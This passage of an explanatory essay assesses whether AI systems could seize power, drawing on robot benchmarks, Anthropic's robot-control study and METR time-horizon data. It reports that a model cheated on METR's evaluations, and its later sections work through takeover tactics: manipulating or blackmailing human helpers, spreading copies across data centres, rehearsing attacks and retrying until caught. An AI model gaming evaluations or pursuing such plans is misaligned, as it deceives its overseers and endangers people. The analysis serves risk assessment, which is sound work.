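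A second explanation is that most robots have little or no sense of touch. A person turning a key can feel it catch, but a robot with only cameras has to judge by sight. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and palm cameras with letting a humanoid pick out single pills and push an exact dose from a syringe. But Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who expected two of his household challenges, fitting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after enough demonstrations. Their success rate across the challenges averaged only about 52%, though, so touch may still matter for doing such jobs reliably.

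Robot models also train with far less computing power than language models. Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 4,000 times as much computation to train as Figure's first Helix model, which also came out in February 2025.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of computing power does not seem to be holding robots back, presumably because developers could buy more if it helped. More computing power is of limited use without more data to train on. Epoch's figures stop in mid-2025, and budgets have risen since. Wallstreetcn's *Figure Rented 30 Homes* reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training its models, now that it has the video to train them on.

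### What robots could do in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated the best available robot on each of 14 tasks. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat a fixed program. The ratings range from an early research stage, where robots have managed only fragments of the task, to production, where companies use them commercially.

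| Task | Rating | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing items of varied weight and fragility | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm worked at close to human speed, in an area closed to people |
| Inspecting things underwater | Production | Small submersibles filmed pipes and cables for paying customers |
| Taking a person through a large building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs carried airport passengers between floors |
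| Delivering food | Pilot | Wheeled robots, robot dogs and drones served small zones in a few cities |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | A humanoid worked for an hour at a claimed 95% accuracy and about a quarter of human speed |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | Robots succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Robots made beds and put clothes away in unfamiliar homes, often after failed attempts |
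| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots plugged cables into easily reached ports, and none had tried the inside of a case |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | Robots turned keys and laced shoes, typically three to five times slower than people |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | A humanoid poured water on leaves and on the floor as well as into pots |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, and none did the whole job |
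| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Robots carried bags outside or dropped them in bins, and none closed a bag |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot held planks in position while a person drove the screws |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots grilled food that people had already cut up |

Robots do best where errors matter little or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse. They were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller obstacle than robots' difficulty in applying their skills to new objects and places, because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

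In September 2026 Figure published its own test of transfer. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested a humanoid running its newest model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, at no more than one minute per toy. When it folded a towel, the four corners had to be within about an inch of one another. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety.

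Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random values, first on human video and then on data for the three chores, collected in other places with other objects. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Alexander Levi's *Figure's Approach Is Built on Pretraining*, a column in a Russian newspaper. A second model with the same design and chore data, but no training on human video, succeeded in fewer than one trial in ten. This is better evidence for learning from human video than one would expect from the 2025 paper.

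A score for whole tasks can hide a high success rate on single steps. If each pick-up works 96% of the time, a robot collecting 14 toys will clear the room on about 56% of attempts. The score also depends heavily on the choice of chores. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, but the company Figure picked three chores and trained for them. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results are its own and have had no independent peer review.

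Humanoids have also done more repetitive jobs in factories. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, in which an earlier Figure robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW also put up extra barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

### Can language models control robots?

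Figure's robots run on models built for movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested whether general reasoning skill carries over to movement. The researchers gave twelve language models from five companies control of several robots, nearly all in simulation.

The simplest were toys: a pendulum to keep upright, a one-legged hopper and a pair of pinball flippers. The researchers invented the pinball task so that the models couldn't have met it in training. The harder bodies were the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29, and a robot arm fixed in place in a kitchen. Most of these could be controlled in more than one of the following ways:

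- **Direct control.** The model chooses each small movement or motor force itself.
- **Code.** The model writes a Python program that controls the robot.
- **Training.** The model sets up a process of trial and error in which a separate neural network, called a policy, learns to control the robot.
- **Supervision.** The model gives instructions to a policy that somebody else has already trained, such as one that makes the dog walk in a chosen direction.

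The researchers made the test easier by pausing the simulation while each model worked out its next move. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 adjustments a second, and the models could make only one every few seconds.

Even so, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up. On 40 kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, the models' success rates with the arm ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and grip the right object.

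Code worked better. Three recent Claude models wrote programs that balanced the dog for nearly two seconds, long enough to show stable balance. But when the dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. No model ever got the humanoid up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at keeping it upright if it started upright.

The models gained the most from supervising a ready-made policy that proposed the arm's movements. Every model did far better in the kitchen this way than it had alone, but the policy did better still without any of them, because the models overrode good suggestions. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overrode the policy more often than two older Claude models and scored lower than they did. The strongest models improved on the policy only on three new tasks that it could not do by itself, and Mythos Preview was the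 only one to solve a significant share of them. The size of that gain is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials.

On the dog, the models supervised by steering a walking policy through eleven navigation tasks, including mazes and a search for a hidden red ball. The best score was 54 out of 100. The models did well at walking to a visible target and badly at anything that required them to remember where they had been. A compass reading helped every model. In the kitchen, a cursor that reported what was at a chosen point and the distance to it raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Most of the other visual aids, such as colour maps of distance, made little difference. The models seem to have lacked basic information about where things were.

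Letting the models reason for longer before acting didn't help much either. On the toy tasks, the newer models did slightly worse with more reasoning. On the navigation tasks, it changed Opus 4.6's score by less than three points. Mythos Preview was an exception. Its score rose from 40 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54 at its highest.

Models showed similar weaknesses in trials with a real robot dog. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way because it lay to the left of a mark on the camera image, and the dog walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and headed towards the glass. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

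Reasoning skill transferred quite well to writing programs and to choosing where a robot should go, but hardly at all to movement itself. The overall score in the study still rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, although neither model had special training in robotics. This suggests that some physical competence comes as a by-product of general progress, starting with the parts closest to planning and seeing.

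The training results bear on Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, since a system that can't walk might still build one that can. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview were the best at training policies, and advanced models trained ones that got the dog to stand reasonably often. All of them failed with the humanoid, but each had only four hours and could train only a very small network. A system with Bostrom's intelligence amplification superpower would have neither limit, though it might still lack enough data.

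### People, machines and laboratories as hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, think that having to wait for better robots wouldn't hold such a system back for long. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that a system with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to act for it, as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking. They add that it might need no robots at all if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

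Their examples show that people respond to AI systems. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and hundreds turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users demanded it back. But attending an event takes little effort, and the people who went to the parade believed it was real and were not working for anyone. A crime boss in prison also has an organisation that he built before he got there. Getting people to do risky work over months is harder, and whether they would do it willingly is a question about whether an AI can win allies.

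There is better evidence that an AI could use robots. Yudkowsky and Soares say that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. Companies' data collection supports this, because people steering robots by remote control can get them to do things that the robots' own software can't yet do. An AI that solved this software problem could therefore get more out of existing robots. There were about five million industrial robots in 2025, but most are fixed to a factory floor and fitted for one job. Better software wouldn't enable an arm that welds car frames to walk around and guard a building.

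Some people doubt that an AI could take over without robots, because factories, power stations and armies need an enormous amount of physical work, and people do most of it. They argue that the AI would depend on the people it had to defeat, who could refuse to work once they realised what was happening.

An AI without physical skill would depend on human labour, but so does every ruler. A dictator can't run a power station alone, and he stays in power because his subjects find it hard to all refuse at once. An AI could exploit the same difficulty, for example by dealing with many groups that don't know about one another. It would be more vulnerable than a dictator in one way, because the workers who supply its electricity could switch it off. How much that matters depends on what the physical work is for.

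### A few physical acts

Some plans need only a few physical acts, such as plugging in a device or carrying out a laboratory procedure. Lack of physical skill is hardly an obstacle to these plans, because an AI without a body can hire someone who need not know the purpose. Obtaining materials and running experiments still takes time, and any helper might become suspicious and tell the police. Better robots would remove the risk from helpers but not the delays.

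A system may soon be able to carry out the simplest procedures without helpers. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm in laboratory automation, because an arm that can't fall over doesn't need split-second adjustments. The models' poor results on kitchen tasks suggest that this would also require a good ready-made control policy.

### Holding territory

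Holding a place against people who want to take it back is harder, because the work never stops and the opponents choose when to attack. Karnofsky thought an AI would need to hold at least one place where it could safely run servers and factories. Robots could do part of this job without skilled hands. Drones and vehicles mainly have to navigate, which is what robots do best, so an AI could use them to patrol a site or attack from the air.

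Somebody would still have to recharge, reload and repair the machines. Rivière and Denain say the best robot dogs can run for about two hours, and long-endurance drones typically last about as long. Robots also work best at sites people have prepared for them, as BMW did with its barriers and 5G network. An attacker would try to cut the network first.

A system could avoid much of this by not having a stronghold. It might run copies of itself in many data centres, so that losing one would do little harm, or own its buildings through a company and leave the police to protect them. Either way it would again rely on people, but on people doing their ordinary jobs.

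### Keeping the hardware running

An AI system needs electricity, cooling and spare parts for as long as it exists. Replacing a failed part in a server is close to the task of connecting cables inside a PC, which no robot had attempted by February 2026. Reliability would be a problem even for work that robots do well. Warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and Amazon's Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item. At 99%, a robot that handled 1,000 items a day would need help about ten times a day, and an AI system that had got rid of people would have nobody to provide that help.

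Maintaining the data centre would be easier than keeping it supplied. The system would also need fuel, a working power grid, and eventually new chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. It could copy a good control program to every robot at once, but it would have to build the robots, and the world installed only a little over 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025. A system that was superhuman at technology research might design better robots, but people or existing machines would have to make the first ones.

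None of this holds a system back while people keep going to work, since electricians repair the grid regardless of which computers use the power. In that time it could gain a great deal of money and influence, and perhaps govern. But it could not safely get rid of its workforce, or provoke a general strike, before it had robots able to run the power stations and repair one another. In Bostrom's scenario, the system may kill people as soon as it acts openly. Without those robots, its own computers would stop soon afterwards, when the fuel ran out or the grid failed.

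## Can AI systems carry out a long plan and recover from their mistakes?

An AI system that had built enough robots to replace its workforce would still have to keep the power stations and factories running for years. Bostrom's strategizing superpower covers deciding what to do, such as which companies to buy or when to act openly. Carrying out those decisions is a different job, and a system with a brilliant plan could still fail at it.

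Planning and execution partly overlap. A good strategist expects mistakes and prefers plans with few steps that must go right the first time. But such a plan may not exist, and a system that often fails at individual steps can't fully make up for this by planning better.

### How errors compound

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system completes the plan only about 37% of the time, because 0.999^1000 is about 0.37.

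Now suppose that the system notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm. The chance of a fatal error at each step falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the system completes the plan 90% of the time. In general,

$$P = \big(1 - e(1 - r)\big)^n$$

where *e* is the chance of an error at each step, *r* is the share of errors that the system repairs and *n* is the number of steps. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this gives:

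| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing with no repairs | Chance of finishing if nine errors in ten are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99% |

Fixing nine out of every ten errors leaves as many errors as making a tenth as many in the first place, so recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. People rely on recovery all the time. Programmers, for example, make mistakes every day and find most of them by running their code.

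But a system can only repair an error it notices. A crashed program is hard to miss, but a wrong guess about an ally's loyalty might cause no trouble for months, and by then many later decisions may depend on it. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. A system that has misunderstood its task may make the same mistake at every step, and it will probably miss the mistake when checking its work because it still has the same misunderstanding.

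### METR's time horizons

The time horizon, the best-known measure of how well AI systems do at long tasks, comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score automatically.
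2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. An AI agent, which is a model together with its harness, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

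An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who set the times knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which every fix exposes another problem.

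METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes most of this growth to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, though its evidence comes from software tasks.

Growth has since sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at only about 4 hours.

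In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

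In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because doing something right half the time isn't reliable by any ordinary standard. The same chart would show plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

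### Is failure equally likely at every moment?

We could estimate reliability at 99%, or on plans much longer than the horizon, if we knew the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. If *t* is the length of the task in human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

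$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and about 6% of the time on four-hour tasks. This is the compounding of errors again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 0.32*h*.

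On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. But METR estimated its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks, however short, and Ord's model applied to the rest. A 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would then imply an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which matches METR's estimate. Even on very short tasks, the agent would succeed only 84% of the time, so a little extra length would bring it down to 80%. The 16% was chosen to fit these estimates, but METR also found direct evidence that difficulty varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes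 and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord gave up his model in February 2026. He had seen an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, called a Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the overall scale, and *k* determines how the risk of failure changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, as in the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than he had thought and worse on short ones.

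On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the half-life model gives a 0.1% chance of success, a *k* of 0.6 gives 6%, and a *k* of 0.37 gives 20%. People would therefore be much more likely than AI systems to finish a very long task even if both had the same 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 10 minutes under the half-life model, but only up to about 40 seconds if *k* were 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

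Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. Because of the wide gap between its two horizons, he had expected its *k* to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI systems. With a *k* of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, still well above METR's figure. Ord suspects there is too little data on any single model to settle the question.

The risk of failure may not fall during a task. If some tasks are much harder than others, an agent will fail most of the hard ones early, and the long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones. In the combined results, agents will then seem less likely to fail as they go along, even if the risk never changes within any task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't show whether the risk within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

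Repeated attempts at the same tasks can show whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails particular tasks. If all tasks at an agent's 50% horizon were equally difficult, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent could always do half of the tasks and never do the others, both attempts would succeed 50% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

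Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated how much shorter the 50% horizon becomes if four attempts in a row must succeed. If the risk were constant within each task, four attempts at a one-hour task would be as risky as one attempt at a four-hour task, so the horizon should be four times shorter, but it was only about 2.4 times shorter. The risk may therefore rise during a task, or human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Zhao's own estimates for the leading models in METR's older data suggest the same, but the result for the newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. Testing the same task at several lengths would help settle this.

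Uneven difficulty can help a system carry out a long plan, because its success rate at the tasks it can do may be much higher than its average. But a plan with hundreds of varied tasks will probably include some that the system always fails, and one of these could stop the whole plan unless the system recognises it in advance and finds a way round it.

### Why the measurements are breaking down

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, but the data were consistent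 with anything from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Cheating made things worse. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts, as R&D World reports:

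| How METR scores attempts that cheat | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated throws away data on some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and neither the highest nor the lowest is a good guide to how the model would do on a real plan. An agent that passes a test through a loophole has not done the work, and there may be no loophole outside the test. But finding an unexpected way to a goal is a useful skill for a system trying to evade its controls.

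The November update solves part of the problem by adding longer tasks, and it also adds tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This training is harder where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. Much of a plan to gain power would be hard to train for in the same way, because it takes a long time to find out whether a decision such as forming an alliance was a good one.

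METR's original tasks also have limitations that METR itself acknowledged, which Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. Very few of the tasks punish mistakes, few involve a scarce resource, and none involve cooperating or competing with other agents. A system that does well on them may still do badly against an opponent who exploits its mistakes.

### Finishing a job

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can complete a whole piece of office work on a computer, which may involve several programs, specialised software and realistic documents. There are 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). The agent gets a full completion score, which counts only tasks it finishes perfectly, and a partial completion score, which gives credit for progress.

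In August *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported results for two models built for this kind of work. The larger, Qwen-CUA-Max, fully completed 21.2% of the tasks and scored 53.3% with partial credit. The smaller completed 18.5% and scored 48.4%. The larger model took an average of 207 steps per task, so if it had been equally likely to fail at each step, it would have got more than 99% of them right. Other models may do better. The gap between full completion and partial credit matters for a plan to gain power, because an unfinished plan can leave a system worse off than if it had never started. For example, a system that steals a password but fails to hide the theft leaves evidence for its opponents.

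OpenAI has published figures on agents doing real research work for its staff. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed. In a November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October the agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under the half-life model, in which failure is equally likely at every moment, a success rate of 46% would fall to about 21% when the length of the task doubled. The estimated 35% is more evidence against that model, although researchers may also choose easier work for their agents when the task is long.

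Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models after training. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Such mistakes compound because neither the agent nor a hurried supervisor notices them.

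Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates from benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing people, since an expert on a project might finish in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs. But at least a threefold difference remains after accounting for this, and Naam also finds that the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. METR's figures are still good evidence that AI systems are improving quickly, but they probably overstate how long a job an agent can do in an ordinary workplace.

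A METR experiment from July suggests that agents also struggle to make steady progress over a long effort. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had worked on for two years. METR compared how much people and agents gained for the same money, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent roughly $2,500 for every 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that did not work. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. The best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets, of at most $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models might do better.

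Other researchers study whether agents stick to a course of action. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, which an agent can end early by making a claim. The paper counts this as a failure and uses survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long it takes for an event to happen, to estimate the risk of failure at each step. It also calculates how many steps agents last on average. Time horizons don't measure this, because an agent can be capable of every step in a plan and still abandon it halfway. But 20 steps is very short compared with a plan that takes months.

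### Retrying and checking

An AI system may not have to get everything right at the first attempt. Karnofsky's argument that systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity depends on a great many copies of them existing. Some copies could check the work of others, and if one failed, another could start again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 99.9%.

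Copies of the same model don't fail independently, though. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so ten attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of them. Further attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. Using several different models would help more if they failed on different tasks.

Retrying also works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy when the goal is to make a program pass its tests or to get into a server. It is much harder to pick the best of ten negotiating strategies, and the models in METR's November update were poor judges of philosophical arguments. A checker from the same family of models may have the same weakness that caused the mistake, or accept a result that exploits a loophole.

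Even when both conditions hold, retrying may be risky. Five independent attempts at the 1,000-step plan with a 37% chance of success give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as repairing nine errors in ten along the way. In a software project, the five attempts use only computing power. But an attempt to break out of a company's network could be discovered, and the company might then change its defences or shut the system down.

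Suppose that a system can keep trying until its opponents catch it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to its being caught and stopped with probability *d*, its overall chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)d}$$

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 37%, a system that its opponents never catch eventually succeeds. Its overall chance is 85% if they catch it after one failure in ten, and 54% if they catch it after half of its failures. If they catch it after every failure, it can't retry, and its chance is 37%. The formula favors the system because it assumes that opponents are no better prepared after a failure that doesn't get it caught.

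A system could make some failures less damaging by practising. It might build a copy of a target's software and attack the copy until it found a method that worked every time. Copying a government, or the particular engineer it wanted to deceive, would be much harder. A system that learned from each failure would also improve between attempts, but lasting improvement from experience is a separate ability.

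Opponents make mistakes too, which reduces how reliable a system needs to be. Security teams overlook warnings, and governments can be slow to act on them. People have also carried out coups and conquests despite making many errors. The system needs to repair its mistakes faster than its opponents can exploit them, which should be easier if it works several times faster than people do.

The covert phase of Bostrom's scenario is a harder case, because the system has to behave well in front of humans the whole time. If it gave itself away once in a million conversations, it would do so about a thousand times in a billion. Running more copies would mean more conversations and so more slips. Most slips would probably go unnoticed or look like ordinary malfunctions, but the system can't take back the ones people notice.

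## Can AI systems learn on the job?

People usually get better at a job with experience. After six months, an employee knows which rules the finance department ignores, which client reads every line, and why somebody abandoned the obvious solution three years ago. Employees learn most of this by trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting.

Training sets a language model's weights, which normally stay the same after release until the company trains a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of telling a model in a chat that it did a good job, which doesn't change its weights. A model therefore knows no more about a job on its hundredth day than on its first, unless something other than the weights preserves its experience.

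### Where a system can keep its experience

The simplest place for a model to learn on the job is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A model can learn a lot from this text during a session. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found that when he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he showed it his own rewrite. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

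Context windows are also too small for a whole job. A person who takes in 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, gets through about 9 million words in 125 working days. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to measure how close AI systems are to human versatility, adds that long contexts take a lot of computation to process and can overload a model's attention.

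Written notes take up less space, but they leave things out. Many harnesses summarise a conversation when it gets too long, which developers call compaction, and some let the model keep a notebook. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary didn't record the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then handing written instructions to the next, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the instructions became.

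A system can also store everything and search for relevant records when it needs them. This handles far more material than a context window can, but the system has to know what to look for. An experienced salesperson may pick up on small signs in dozens of conversations and sense that a customer is about to leave, but a search would not pick out any of those signs.

The remaining option is to train the weights further. This can improve skills as well as store facts, and it takes up no room in the context window. But new training tends to destroy old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and an old task requires *w*₁ to be 2. Training on that task leaves the weights at (2, 0). A new task requires the two weights to add up to 10. Raising either weight helps by the same amount, so ordinary training raises both equally and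 ends at (6, 4). The model can now do the new task but not the old one, even though (2, 8) would have worked for both.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Dynamic architectures add capacity for each new skill, so the model keeps growing. Regularization limits changes to the weights that matter most for what the model already knows. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

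$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old training, *F*ᵢ is how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the old task doesn't depend on *w*₂, so training leaves *w*₁ at 2 and moves *w*₂ to 8. In a large model, many weights serve several skills, and protecting all of them makes it harder for the model to learn anything new.

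Companies have another reason to keep a model's weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, points out that people trust AI systems partly because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, which could make it less secure.

### Patel's argument

Patel thinks large companies weren't using language models more in 2025 because the models lacked continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten and still hired people, because people improved as they learned what he and his audience liked.

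Patel used this to dispute a claim by Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, that AI would automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress in AI stalled, because companies could collect data on each task. He estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models might do many subtasks but couldn't build the context that an employee needs. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

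One podcaster's experience is limited evidence about the whole economy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, thought that some extra training would probably fix the transcript problem and that nobody had yet made this easy to do. He also pointed out that the AI agents of the time couldn't match human programmers who had only three hours for a task. Three hours is too short for much learning on the job, so something else must have been holding the agents back. That objection is weaker now that agents can finish work that would take a newcomer days, and the gap in learning probably matters more.

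### Knowledge of people and institutions

A stronger claim is that power depends on this kind of learning. To win a vote in a parliament, it helps to know which members are bluffing, who owes whom a favour, and who will leak. This knowledge is local, because it is useless in another parliament, and it goes out of date when somebody resigns. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words.

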